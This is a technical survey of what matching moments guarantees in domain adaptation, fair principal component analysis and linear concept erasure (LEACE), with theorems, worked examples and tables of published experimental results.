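Zellinger, Moser and Saminger-Platz (2020), in *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation*, consider representations whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. Let p and q be the source and target densities. Their L1 distance is ‖p − q‖₁ = ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx, which is 0 for identical densities and 2 for densities that do not overlap. For any classifier, the largest difference between its source and target errors, over all labelling rules the domains might share, is exactly half this distance. Guaranteeing that the two errors are close for every labelling rule therefore requires a small L1 distance.

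Equal moments alone do not make the distance small. Let p be uniform on the two intervals (0.146, 0.5) and (0.854, 1), and let q be uniform on the rest of the unit interval. Both densities have mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, but they do not overlap, so their L1 distance is 2. If the correct label is 1 wherever p is positive and 0 elsewhere, a classifier that always answers 1 makes no errors on the source p and is wrong on every point of the target q.

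### The entropy gap

The differential entropy h(p) = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx measures how spread out a density p is, in nats. The maximum-entropy density p\* is the one with the largest entropy among all densities with a given list of moments. For a given mean and variance on the whole real line, p\* is the Gaussian. On the unit interval, p\* is the exponential of a polynomial, and for mean 1/2 and variance 1/12 it is the uniform density.

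The entropy gap h(p\*) − h(p) measures how much structure p has beyond its listed moments. If p and q have exactly the same listed moments and each has a gap of at most ε, we can bound the distance between them in four steps.

1. The gap equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖p\*) = ∫ p ln(p/p\*). This is because ln p\* is a polynomial in the listed moments, so it has the same average under p as under p\*.
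2. Pinsker's inequality states that the L1 distance is at most √(2D). Hence ‖p − p\*‖₁ ≤ √(2ε), and likewise for q.
3. Since p and q have the same moments, they have the same maximum-entropy density p\*.
4. By the triangle inequality, ‖p − q‖₁ ≤ 2√(2ε) = √(8ε).

With a gap of 0.01 nats for each density, the L1 distance is at most about 0.28, so a classifier's error differs between the domains by at most about 0.14 if the domains share a labelling. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of the source is therefore wrong on at most about 19% of the target. In the example with four intervals, each density is uniform on half of the unit interval and has a gap of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This gives a bound of 2.35, which is useless because the L1 distance between two densities never exceeds 2.

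This argument places no restriction on the classifier, so it also applies to concept erasure. When two groups are equally common, the best accuracy any classifier, linear or nonlinear, can achieve in telling them apart is 1/2 + ‖p − q‖₁/4.

| Entropy gap of each density (nats) | Largest L1 distance | Largest difference in error | Highest accuracy of any reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 52% |
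| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 57% |
| 0.072 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 100% |

The third row gives the gap between a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The Laplace has a sharper peak and heavier tails. (The four steps also hold on the whole real line.) The gaps of independent coordinates add up, so seven independent Laplace coordinates are enough to make the bound useless. For 768 independent coordinates to have a total gap below 0.01 nats, the average gap must be below about 0.00001 nats.

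### Moments that match only approximately

Moments estimated from samples never match exactly, and two distributions whose moments differ only slightly can still be far apart in L1 distance. Zellinger and colleagues give the example of two normal distributions, cut off at 0 and 1, with equal variances and different means. Both have an entropy gap of zero. If the means are 0.50 and 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.001, the means are ten standard deviations apart, so the distributions barely overlap.

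The full theorem therefore adds smoothness conditions. Let m be the highest order of moment, with m at least 2. As well as having an entropy gap of at most ε, each density must satisfy |ln p| ≤ (3m − 6)/2 everywhere. For each coordinate, the m-th derivative of the log-density must have a root-mean-square size of at most 5^(m−4). If μ_p and μ_q are the lists of moments, then

‖p − q‖₁ ≤ √(2C) · ‖μ_p − μ_q‖₁ + √(8ε), with C = 2e^((3m−1)/2),

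provided that the moment difference ‖μ_p − μ_q‖₁ is at most 1/(2C(m + 1)). With m = 5, the factor √(2C) is about 66, and each density must stay between 0.011 and 90. With m = 2, the first smoothness condition becomes ln p = 0, which only the uniform density satisfies. As stated, then, the theorem gives nothing useful for means and variances alone. Zellinger and colleagues note that looser conditions are possible at the price of a more complicated constant.

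This version of the theorem also leaves out the covariances, because its list contains only the moments of single coordinates. The list needs just m moments per coordinate, but the maximum-entropy density then has independent coordinates, so any dependence between coordinates adds to the gap. For two Gaussian coordinates with a correlation of 0.6, the dependence alone produces a gap of 0.22 nats. The bound on the L1 distance is then 1.34, even if the correlation is the same in both domains. The four-step argument for exact matches avoids this problem because its list of moments can include the covariances.

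The theorem requires far more data than ordinary datasets contain. For five coordinates and moments up to order 5, Zellinger and colleagues calculate a guarantee that holds with probability 0.8 given 6.3 billion examples from each domain. Zellinger's doctoral thesis, *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020), reports that a training penalty on differences between such moments often outperformed methods that match distributions more closely. The theorem can't explain this success, because the experiments used far fewer examples than it requires.

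### Rejecting a target whose moments differ

The second theorem makes no assumption about the target inputs, but the algorithm may refuse to make predictions. In the framework of *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024), an algorithm receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, then either rejects the target or outputs a classifier. Any classifier it outputs must, with high probability, have low target error. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm must accept with high probability, so it cannot always reject. The source inputs must follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian.

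For a chosen degree k, the moment-matching algorithm has three steps.

1. Estimate the target's moments up to order 2k, and reject if any of them is not close to the corresponding source moment.
2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial g of degree k to the source labels, coded as +1 and −1, by minimising the squared error.
3. Output the classifier that answers with the sign of g(x).

The proof depends on squared loss. The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is itself a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average is a weighted sum of moments up to order 2k. If these moments match, the average squared difference between any two such polynomials is about the same on the source and the target. The absolute difference is not a polynomial, so matching moments does not control its average in the same way.

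The true labelling rule f only takes the values ±1 and is usually not a polynomial either. The theorem therefore requires two sandwiching polynomials of degree k, with p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) at every point x and a small average of (p_up − p_down)² on the source. The sandwiching degree of f is the lowest degree at which such a pair exists for a given error. Since f lies between the two polynomials,

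(g − f)² ≤ 2(g − p_down)² + 2(p_up − p_down)²

at every point. The right-hand side is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average is about the same in both domains. On the source it is small, because g fits the labels well and the two sandwiching polynomials are close together. The average of (g − f)² on the target is therefore small too. Wherever the sign of g is wrong, (g − f)² is at least 1, so the target error rate is no larger than this average.

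Sandwiching polynomials bound f from above and below everywhere. An ordinary polynomial approximation would not be enough, because it can be close to f on average over the source but far from it in a region with few source points and many target points. Sandwiching polynomials also yield a bound on accuracy, whereas the degree-N theorem covers only convex losses.

If no rule in the family fits both domains perfectly, the target error is at most 32λ + ε, where λ is the smallest sum of source and target errors that a single rule in the family can achieve. Some dependence on λ is unavoidable, because the algorithm must accept a target whose inputs match the source even if its labels are reversed, as they are in the interval example of Zhao and colleagues. The bound of Zellinger and colleagues also includes λ when the labelling rules differ.

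### The degree needed for a linear threshold

A halfspace, or linear threshold rule, labels each point by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. For a Gaussian source, Klivans and colleagues show that general halfspaces have a sandwiching degree of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Their construction extends the one Diakonikolas and colleagues used for their theorem on k-wise independence. The degree cannot be much lower, because polynomials of much lower degree cannot approximate every halfspace to error ε even on the source.

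At an error of 10%, 1/ε² is again 100. A representation with 768 coordinates has more than 10^133 distinct moments up to that order, which is too many to compute, let alone match.

Tests designed for halfspaces run much faster. If the boundary passes through the origin, an algorithm by Klivans and colleagues runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. For general halfspaces that label both domains without error, the time is d^O(log(1/ε)), and the method depends on how common the rarer label is.

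- If both labels are reasonably common in the source, the algorithm estimates the boundary very precisely. It then counts the target points that lie so close to the boundary that their label is uncertain, and rejects if there are too many.
- If one label is extremely rare, the algorithm cannot locate the boundary. Instead it matches moments up to an order of about log(1/ε), which is enough to show that few target points lie far enough out to have the rare label.

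Some other families of rules have no efficient test of this kind. Klivans and colleagues prove that, under a Gaussian source, learning arbitrary convex sets to within 10% error takes at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples for large d, even when the labels contain no errors.

### Improvements from 2024 to 2026

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, use a test that depends on the classifier. They first learn a classifier f̂ from the source, then compare its Chow parameters, which are the averages of f̂(x) times each product of coordinates, as well as the ordinary moments. The rate at which f̂ disagrees with the true rule f is (1 − E[f̂f])/2, and sandwiching gives

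E[f̂f] ≥ E[f̂ · p_up] − E[p_up − p_down].

The right-hand side contains only Chow parameters and moments, so matching them limits the disagreement on the target. The sandwiching polynomials now need only a small average gap, not a small average squared gap. For some families of rules, such as logical circuits of constant depth, this exponentially shortens the best known running time. The error bound also improves, from 32λ + ε to about λ plus the lowest source error that a rule in the family can achieve. But the degree for halfspaces is still of order 1/ε².

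A moment test can also reject a harmless target. Suppose the source is uniform on [−1, 1] and the target is uniform on [0, 1]. The target density is never more than twice the source density, so under a shared labelling no classifier's error more than doubles. But the means are 0 and 1/2, so a test for equal moments would reject the target. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, use the same pair of distributions to argue that exact matching is too strict. Their method only requires certain target averages not to exceed a fixed multiple of the source averages. It removes the target points that break this condition and predicts labels for the rest.

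For combinations of k halfspaces, such as a network with one hidden layer of k threshold units, *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) reduces the known bound on the sandwiching degree under a Gaussian from exponential in k to about k⁵, at a fixed error of 0.1. This is still far above degree two.

The most recent result, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026), lowers the error bound to λ + ε. For halfspaces under a Gaussian source, the best known running time for this guarantee is still d to a power of about 1/ε². Stavropoulos also proves that the power must be at least of order 1/ε for any statistical-query algorithm, meaning one that uses the data only through approximate averages. Moment methods are statistical-query algorithms, so no fixed low order of moments is enough for every error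 level.

### What means and covariances guarantee on their own

If two groups have exactly equal means and covariances and are both nearly Gaussian, the entropy argument limits how well any reader, including a deep network, can tell them apart. It gives no useful guarantee for groups that are far from Gaussian.

The original sandwiching theorem gives an even weaker guarantee. Matching moments up to order 2 corresponds to k = 1, so the sandwiching polynomials must be linear. A linear function that stays above −1 on the whole space must be constant. So the tightest linear sandwich for any halfspace is the pair of constants 1 and −1, which contains no information about the boundary.

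The version with Chow parameters allows quadratic sandwiching polynomials, which give a modest guarantee for a classifier that always gives the same answer. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a point exceeds the mean in some direction. For any t > 0, the quadratic ((z + 1/t)/(t + 1/t))² is never negative and is at least 1 when z ≥ t, so the share of points with z ≥ t is at most its average, 1/(1 + t²). This is Cantelli's inequality. If the rare label occurs only beyond three standard deviations, at most 10% of the target can have it. In a Gaussian, 0.13% of points lie that far out.

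The bound weakens as the boundary approaches the mean, where it equals 1. It is the best possible bound, since the earlier example that takes the value 3 with chance 1/4 and −1 with chance 3/4 attains it exactly. Means and covariances can therefore certify a constant answer when the boundary is far from the bulk of the data, but not when the classifier splits the data near the middle, as classifiers usually do.

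### Why deep-network activations are hard to check

Applying the entropy argument to a network's activations requires showing that their entropy gap is small, which means showing that a distribution with hundreds of dimensions is close to a Gaussian. Klivans and colleagues note that testing whether distributions are close can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, even in simple cases. It is easier to show that the gap is large. When the listed moments are the means and covariances, the gap in any single direction is never larger than the total gap, so one clearly non-Gaussian direction can be enough to make the bound useless. Many networks use units that output exactly zero for a large share of inputs. Such activations have no density, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

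The moment test uses only computable quantities, but its guarantee depends on knowing the source distribution and the sandwiching degree of the labelling rule. We generally know neither for the activations of a trained deep network. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) relaxes the first requirement, replacing the Gaussian with any bounded source distribution whose polynomials satisfy a tail condition. Its fully polynomial-time example is a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which is much simpler than the later layers of a language model.

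The required precision is another obstacle. The proof by Klivans and colleagues requires each moment to match within ε/(100B²d^(4k)), where B limits the coefficients of the sandwiching polynomials. With 768 coordinates, k = 1, B = 1 and an error ε of 10%, the tolerance is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Estimating a moment of ordinary size that precisely would take about 10²⁹ examples. Even then, the error bound would contain λ, and Stavropoulos points out that λ generally cannot be estimated without target labels.

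## Fair PCA: equal group means and covariances in tabular data

A table of loan applicants usually has tens of columns, while a network layer has hundreds of coordinates, so the table's group means and covariances are easier to estimate precisely. Fair principal component analysis (fair PCA) compresses each applicant's record into a few numbers and aims to prevent a classifier trained on them from using a protected attribute such as sex, race or age. Deleting the protected column is not enough, because other columns often predict it. The developer who compresses the data may not know which classifiers other people will train, so the protection has to cover a whole family of classifiers.

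### Demographic parity

Suppose a classifier's answer Ŷ is 1 for "grant the loan" and 0 for "refuse", and the protected attribute Z divides the applicants into two groups. The classifier satisfies demographic parity if it grants loans at the same rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1).

The parity gap is the absolute difference between these two rates. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports the 80% rule, under which the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher.

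If the compressed records have the same distribution in both groups, every classifier that uses only those records satisfies demographic parity, because the set of records it labels 1 has the same probability in both groups. More generally, the parity gap of any such classifier is at most half the L1 distance between the two groups' distributions, so the entropy argument for nearly Gaussian groups also limits the parity gap.

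Parity can reduce accuracy. If a larger share of one group repays its loans, a classifier that predicts repayment at equal rates for both groups must make some mistakes, just as a domain-invariant classifier must when class proportions differ between domains. Equality of opportunity, a weaker alternative, requires equal rates only among people whose true label is 1. A developer can aim for it by applying the same moment constraints only to those people.

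### Moment constraints on a single classifier

Before fair PCA, researchers constrained the classifier itself. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, trained logistic regressions and support vector machines (SVMs) while keeping the covariance between the protected attribute and the decision score close to zero. The score d(x) is the signed distance of a record x from the decision boundary, and the constraint is

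|(1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)| ≤ c.

Unlike the 80% rule, this constraint is convex in the weights of a linear classifier, so training stays fast. On census and bank-marketing data, smaller covariances were associated with ratios closer to 100%. Zafar and colleagues note that they observed this relation but could not derive it.

Zero covariance means the two groups have equal mean scores, which does not guarantee equal acceptance rates. In the earlier mirror-image example, the mean scores are equal, but a threshold at zero accepts 25% of one group and 75% of the other. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) collects published counterexamples and attributes the problem to points far from the boundary.

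*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (Olfat and Aswani, 2017) calls the equal-means constraint "fairly weak" and adds a limit, s, on the difference between the two groups' score variances. If w is the classifier's weight vector and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the groups' covariance matrices, the added constraint is |wᵀ(Σ₊ − Σ₋)w| ≤ s. This constraint is usually not convex, so the paper's algorithm solves a sequence of convex approximations. The mirror-image scores also have equal variances, so they satisfy this constraint too, and the parity gap is still 50 points.

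In *Optimization Hierarchy for Fair Statistical Decision Problems*, Aswani and Olfat (2019) extend the list of constraints to any order. For a score δ they require

E[Zᵐδ^q] = E[Zᵐ] · E[δ^q] for all m up to g and all q up to h.

Zafar and colleagues' rule is the case m = q = 1. Requiring equal variances also adds the case q = 2. If the joint moment generating function of Z and δ is finite near zero, as it is for bounded variables, the equations hold for all m and q if and only if the score is independent of the attribute.

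With finitely many constraints, Aswani and Olfat bound a distance from independence that lies between 0 and 1. For a score and an attribute that never exceed 1 in absolute value, the bound is about 0.61 at g = h = 2 and still about 0.22 at g = h = 10. Even a small distance may not protect the attribute. In one of their examples, the score is the attribute divided by n. As n grows, the score approaches a constant, so the distance shrinks to zero, but multiplying the score by n recovers the attribute exactly.

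### Fair PCA as a convex problem

Ordinary PCA chooses k perpendicular directions that keep as much of the data's variance as possible. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the whole table and the columns of V are unit vectors along these directions, PCA chooses V to maximise trace(VᵀΣV) and replaces each record x with the k numbers Vᵀx. *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis* (Olfat and Aswani, 2018) adds constraints on the mean and covariance of those numbers within each group.

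1. Write the problem in terms of the projection matrix P = VVᵀ. The variance kept is then trace(ΣP), which is linear in P.
2. Replace the requirement that P has rank k, which is not convex, with the requirement that its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most k. Without fairness constraints, the k leading eigenvectors of the solution still give ordinary PCA.
3. Let f be the difference between the two group means, and require fᵀPf ≤ δ². This is linear in P, and δ = 0 makes the projected means equal.
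4. Limit the largest eigenvalue, in absolute size, of Vᵀ(Σ₊ − Σ₋)V. After adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance difference, one can express this limit with two convex matrix inequalities.
5. Solve the resulting semidefinite program and keep the k leading eigenvectors of P.

Their justification resembles the entropy argument. Suppose a linear reader's output is Gaussian in each group, with means m₊ and m₋ and variances s₊ and s₋. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference between the groups, at any threshold, to

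½ √(s₋/s₊ + (m₊ − m₋)²/s₊ + ln(s₊/s₋) − 1),

which is zero when the means and variances agree. For other distributions, the bound has extra terms that measure how far each group is from a Gaussian, and equal moments do not remove them.

### Two Gaussian groups with unequal spread

Suppose one compressed feature is Gaussian with mean 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The two densities cross where e^(−x²/2) = ½e^(−x²/8), which gives x² = ln 2/0.375 and |x| ≈ 1.36. If the groups are equally common, the best classifier guesses B when |x| exceeds 1.36. It guesses B for 17% of group A and 50% of group B, so it is right about 66% of the time.

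A linear threshold can also produce a parity gap here. A lender who accepts everyone above 1.36 accepts 9% of group A and 25% of group B. Raising the threshold to 3 reduces these rates to 0.13% and 6.7%, which narrows the parity gap but fails the 80% rule more badly, because the ratio of the two rates is only 2%. A threshold of 0 gives equal rates, so testing only at that threshold would miss the disparity.

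Halving group B's values would make the two distributions identical, so no classifier could predict an applicant's group better than chance. But this edit requires knowing each new applicant's group. Fair PCA applies the same projection to everyone, so it can only search for directions in which the two groups' variances are already equal.

Sometimes there is such a direction. If we add a second, independent Gaussian feature with standard deviation 2 in group A and 1 in group B, both groups have variance (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 along the diagonal (1, 1), so projecting onto it hides the group completely. Projecting onto the other diagonal, (1, −1), also hides the group, but keeping both diagonals reveals it again, because the covariance between them is −1.5 in A and +1.5 in B. In general, an exact match can keep at most half of the dimensions, apart from any in which the covariance difference is already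 zero. If group B varies more than group A in every direction, no projection gives an exact match.

### The closed-form version

*Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) starts from the ideal that no function of the compressed record should depend on the group. Projections cannot always achieve this. For example, if one group's records all lie at the origin and the other's lie on a circle around it, any projection onto a line puts the first group at 0 and almost all of the second elsewhere.

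They therefore require only equal group means, which is the same as requiring every linear function of the compressed record to have zero covariance with the group. This removes the need for a semidefinite program.

1. Compute the difference f between the group means.
2. Restrict the data to the directions perpendicular to f.
3. Run ordinary PCA on what remains.

For two Gaussian groups with the same covariance matrix, matching their means removes all information about the group. The method removes one dimension for two groups and at most m − 1 dimensions for m groups. On synthetic data, it took less than half a second with 800 columns, while the semidefinite program took over 2,000 seconds with 100.

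To reduce covariance differences as well, Kleindessner and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of the covariance difference within the directions perpendicular to f. They keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are closest to zero, typically 50% or 85% of the dimensions, and run PCA on those. This approximation can miss good directions. In the two-feature example, the eigenvalues are −3 and 3, equally far from zero, so the method does not single out the diagonal, where the two differences cancel.

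A variant of fair PCA gives up some fairness for accuracy by appending the ordinary PCA output, multiplied by a small number λ. If λ is above zero, anyone with the combined output can recover everything ordinary PCA kept by dividing the appended part by λ, so the protection depends on training later classifiers with a penalty on large weights.

### Matching whole distributions

In *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) replace the moment constraints with a limit on the maximum mean discrepancy between the projected groups. They compute this discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel, so it covers moments of every order. The problem is no longer convex, so they search directly over sets of perpendicular directions and prove only that the search approaches a local optimum.

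Their counterexample to moment matching uses data with three features. One group is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance 0.1·I + J, where I is the identity matrix and every entry of J is 1. The other is an equal mixture of two tight clusters, centred at (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). Both groups have the same mean and covariance, so the moment constraints still allow ordinary PCA to keep the direction (1, 1, 1). Along this direction, the Gaussian group forms one broad hump and the mixture forms two narrow peaks, and the best possible classifier would identify the group correctly about 81% of the time.

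Lee and colleagues' method merged the two groups when it reduced the data to two dimensions. The only plane in which the groups have the same distribution is perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), and it contains about 6% of the total variance. Hiding group membership in this example therefore discards nearly everything that ordinary PCA would keep.

### What kernel readers recovered

Olfat and Aswani tested their version of fair PCA on 15 public datasets. They treated one attribute in each as protected, even in datasets that don't describe people, such as one about wines. They reduced each dataset to five components and trained linear and Gaussian-kernel SVMs to predict the protected attribute. The table gives the largest difference, at any threshold, between the two groups' rates of positive predictions on held-out data. If the groups are equally common, a difference of g means that the SVM predicts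 the attribute correctly with probability ½ + g/2 at that threshold.

| Dataset | Linear: PCA | Linear: means | Linear: means and covariances | Kernel: PCA | Kernel: means | Kernel: means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Steel | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Adult Income | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
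| Statlog | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| E. coli | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| German Credit | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Magic | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Equalizing the group means removed most of the gap for linear readers but less than a third of the gap for kernel readers. Adding the covariance constraint reduced the kernel gap on 12 datasets and increased it on three, including Magic. Part of every remaining gap is sampling noise, because the largest difference over all thresholds is almost never zero in a finite test set.

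The average share of variance kept fell from 50% with ordinary PCA to 36% with equal means and 27% with both constraints. The loss of useful information was often smaller. When Olfat and Aswani trained linear SVMs for a separate task on each dataset, the average AUROC was 0.72 with ordinary PCA, 0.71 with equal means and 0.68 with both constraints. On wine quality, both constraints cut the variance kept from 50% to 10%, but the AUROC fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. On the recidivism data, the AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.52, close to chance.

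Their earlier fair SVM uses all the columns and constrains the mean and variance of a single classifier's scores. It averaged an AUROC of 0.78 and a gap of 0.13, compared with a gap of 0.12 for the linear SVMs on the fully constrained components. A developer who controls the final classifier can get similar parity with less loss of accuracy, though some of the difference in accuracy comes from compressing the data to five components.

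Olfat and Aswani also clustered about 6,000 women by their daily activity, as a health insurer might, with age over 40 as the protected attribute. Overall, 36% of the women were over 40. After ordinary PCA, that share ranged from 9% to 43% across the three clusters. With the mean constraint it ranged from 33% to 39%, and with both the mean and covariance constraints it ranged from 36% to 37%.

### Parity gaps on income, credit and recidivism data

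Kleindessner and colleagues compared all these versions on classifiers trained for ordinary tasks. For Adult Income, the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is sex. Each entry below shows accuracy in per cent, then the parity gap. The covariance row uses the version that keeps half the dimensions, and the last row for each number of components uses the stricter setting of Lee and colleagues' method.

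| Components | Matched between groups | Linear SVM | Kernel SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing (PCA) | 79.9 / 0.20 | 82.0 / 0.20 | 81.2 / 0.22 |
| 2 | Means | 77.3 / 0.02 | 80.2 / 0.06 | 78.6 / 0.04 |
| 2 | Means and covariances | 75.1 / 0.00 | 75.9 / 0.01 | 75.3 / 0.01 |
| 2 | Whole distributions | 76.7 / 0.02 | 79.1 / 0.01 | 77.7 / 0.02 |
| 10 | Nothing (PCA) | 82.7 / 0.18 | 93.6 / 0.16 | 89.1 / 0.20 |
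| 10 | Means | 81.3 / 0.04 | 93.4 / 0.16 | 88.2 / 0.16 |
| 10 | Means and covariances | 75.1 / 0.00 | 86.9 / 0.09 | 82.9 / 0.07 |
| 10 | Whole distributions | 75.1 / 0.00 | 83.6 / 0.05 | 80.3 / 0.04 |

Always answering "no" gives 75.1% accuracy and a parity gap of zero, so the linear SVMs with the same results predicted income no better than that. With two components, matching whole distributions gave the kernel SVM the same small gap as matching means and covariances, but 3.2 points more accuracy. With ten components, matching means did not change the kernel SVM's parity gap.

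The nonlinear results with ten components need some caution. On German Credit, the kernel SVM reached 99.9% accuracy with both ordinary PCA and equal means, while the linear SVM reached about 74%. Such high accuracy on credit risk is hard to explain unless the classifier was trained on the records used to score it. A classifier that has memorised the true labels reproduces any difference in those labels between groups, whatever the compression removed. Consistent with this, the kernel SVM's parity gap was 0.12 in both cases. The same problem may affect the high accuracies on Adult Income, so Olfat and Aswani's held-out gaps are better evidence of what a nonlinear classifier can recover.

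On COMPAS, a recidivism dataset with 11 columns and race as the protected attribute, removing a single direction reduced a linear classifier's parity gap from 0.18 to 0.05 and its accuracy from 64.8% to 64.7%. The kernel SVM's gap fell less, from 0.21 to 0.16. With two components, the covariance versions had larger gaps than the version that equalizes only the means, for all three classifiers. But small differences in this table mean little. With ten components, the mean and covariance versions use the same subspace, yet the neural network's gap was 0.09 in one run and 0.12 in another.

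The name "fair PCA" also covers methods that instead aim to balance how much detail the compression loses in each group, as *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) does. Balancing this loss does not hide group membership. When Kleindessner and colleagues tested an older method of this type, its parity gaps were roughly as large as those of ordinary PCA.

### When the second moment was enough

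Matching covariances came closest to full removal on wine quality, where the kernel reader's gap fell from 0.51 to 0.13, and on Adult Income, where it fell from 0.35 to 0.15. In these five-component representations, most of what the kernel reader found after mean matching was probably a difference in covariance, as it would be for nearly Gaussian groups. On E. coli and Statlog, gaps of 0.54 and 0.44 remained, so the groups must have differed in other ways or still had very different covariances. These explanations are inferred from the readers' success, because the experiments did not measure how close any group was to a Gaussian.

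The columns of such tables are often far from Gaussian, since many record yes-or-no answers or categories. A component that adds up many weakly related columns can still be close to Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, but a component dominated by one category cannot. Keeping more components makes it more likely that some are dominated by one category.

For a single yes-or-no column, equal means are enough without any Gaussian assumption, because the share of "yes" answers determines the distribution. Two such columns also need equal covariances, and three also need equal third moments. For example, three columns can each be "yes" half the time and be independent in pairs in both groups, while the number of "yes" answers is always even in one group and odd in the other. The means and covariances are then identical in the two groups, but counting the "yes" answers identifies the group every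 time.

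## LEACE: equal class means in embeddings, and what nonlinear readers recover

Fair PCA equalises group means while compressing a record to a few numbers. Developers who share text or image embeddings usually want to keep the rest of the vector, because other people will use it for tasks not yet chosen. LEACE equalises the class means while otherwise changing the vectors as little as possible. Researchers developed it after several years of trying to remove gender from word embeddings.

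### From a gender direction to repeated projection

Word embeddings give each word a fixed vector, and words that occur in similar contexts have nearby vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used analogies to show that these vectors contain gender stereotypes. Their "she is to he" pairs included midwife–doctor and sewing–carpentry. They estimated a gender direction from differences such as "she" minus "he", and removed the component along it from the vector of every word that ought to be gender-neutral. The most stereotyped remaining pairs were milder, such as hostess–bartender.

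Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that this edit mostly hid the stereotypes. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 most towards "she", and clustered the edited vectors into two groups without labels. The groups matched the original lean of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. "Nurse" was no longer close to openly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A kernel SVM trained on 1,000 edited words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the edit.

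These results are not evidence against equal means, because the edit left the means unequal. The direction from "he" to "she" comes from a few openly gendered words, and the means of thousands of stereotyped words also differ in other directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) removed ten hand-picked gender directions, and a linear classifier was still right 80.7% of the time.

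Their own method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), learns the directions from data. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the vectors onto the directions that the classifier does not use, and trains a new classifier on the result. It repeats these steps until no linear classifier does better than guessing the majority class. Removing ten learned directions reduced linear accuracy to 54.4%, and 35 rounds reduced it to 49.3%. A network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, although a kernel SVM did no better than chance.

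INLP removes more than it needs to. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduced RLACE, which searches directly for the projection that leaves the best linear classifier with the largest loss. They tested it on short biographies encoded by BERT, where always guessing the majority gender is right 53.5% of the time. Removing one RLACE direction reduced a linear reader's accuracy from 99.8% to 52.2%, while removing one INLP direction left it at 99.3%. INLP needed many more directions, and removing 50 brought gender accuracy down to chance but also lowered accuracy at predicting the person's profession from 79.9% to 71.3%. After RLACE, profession accuracy was 79.2%. On word embeddings, nonlinear readers still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy after RLACE.

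Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that an even simpler method, projecting out the line between the two class means, worked about as well against linear readers as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less. The equal-means theorem explains why removing one direction is enough for two classes.

### Deriving the smallest edit

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the representation X, and let Σ_XZ be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of X and the class indicators. An affine edit r(x) = Px + b changes Σ_XZ into PΣ_XZ, so it makes the class means equal exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, including P = 0, which maps every input to the same vector. LEACE is the solution with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖². The derivation is short if X has mean zero and Σ has an inverse.

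1. Whiten the data. Let W = Σ^(−1/2) and Y = WX, so that the coordinates of Y are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Write the edited vector as AY, where A is the matrix to find. The original vector is W⁻¹Y, so the mean squared change is the sum of the squared entries of A − W⁻¹.
3. Write the condition in the same terms. It becomes AWΣ_XZ = 0, so each row of A must be perpendicular to the columns of WΣ_XZ, which are the directions in which the whitened data covary with the concept.
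4. Find the nearest such matrix. Projecting those directions out of each row of W⁻¹ gives A = W⁻¹(I − Q), where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ.
5. Undo the whitening by substituting Y = WX, which gives r(X) = X − W⁻¹QWX.

For data with mean μ, the full formula is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ).

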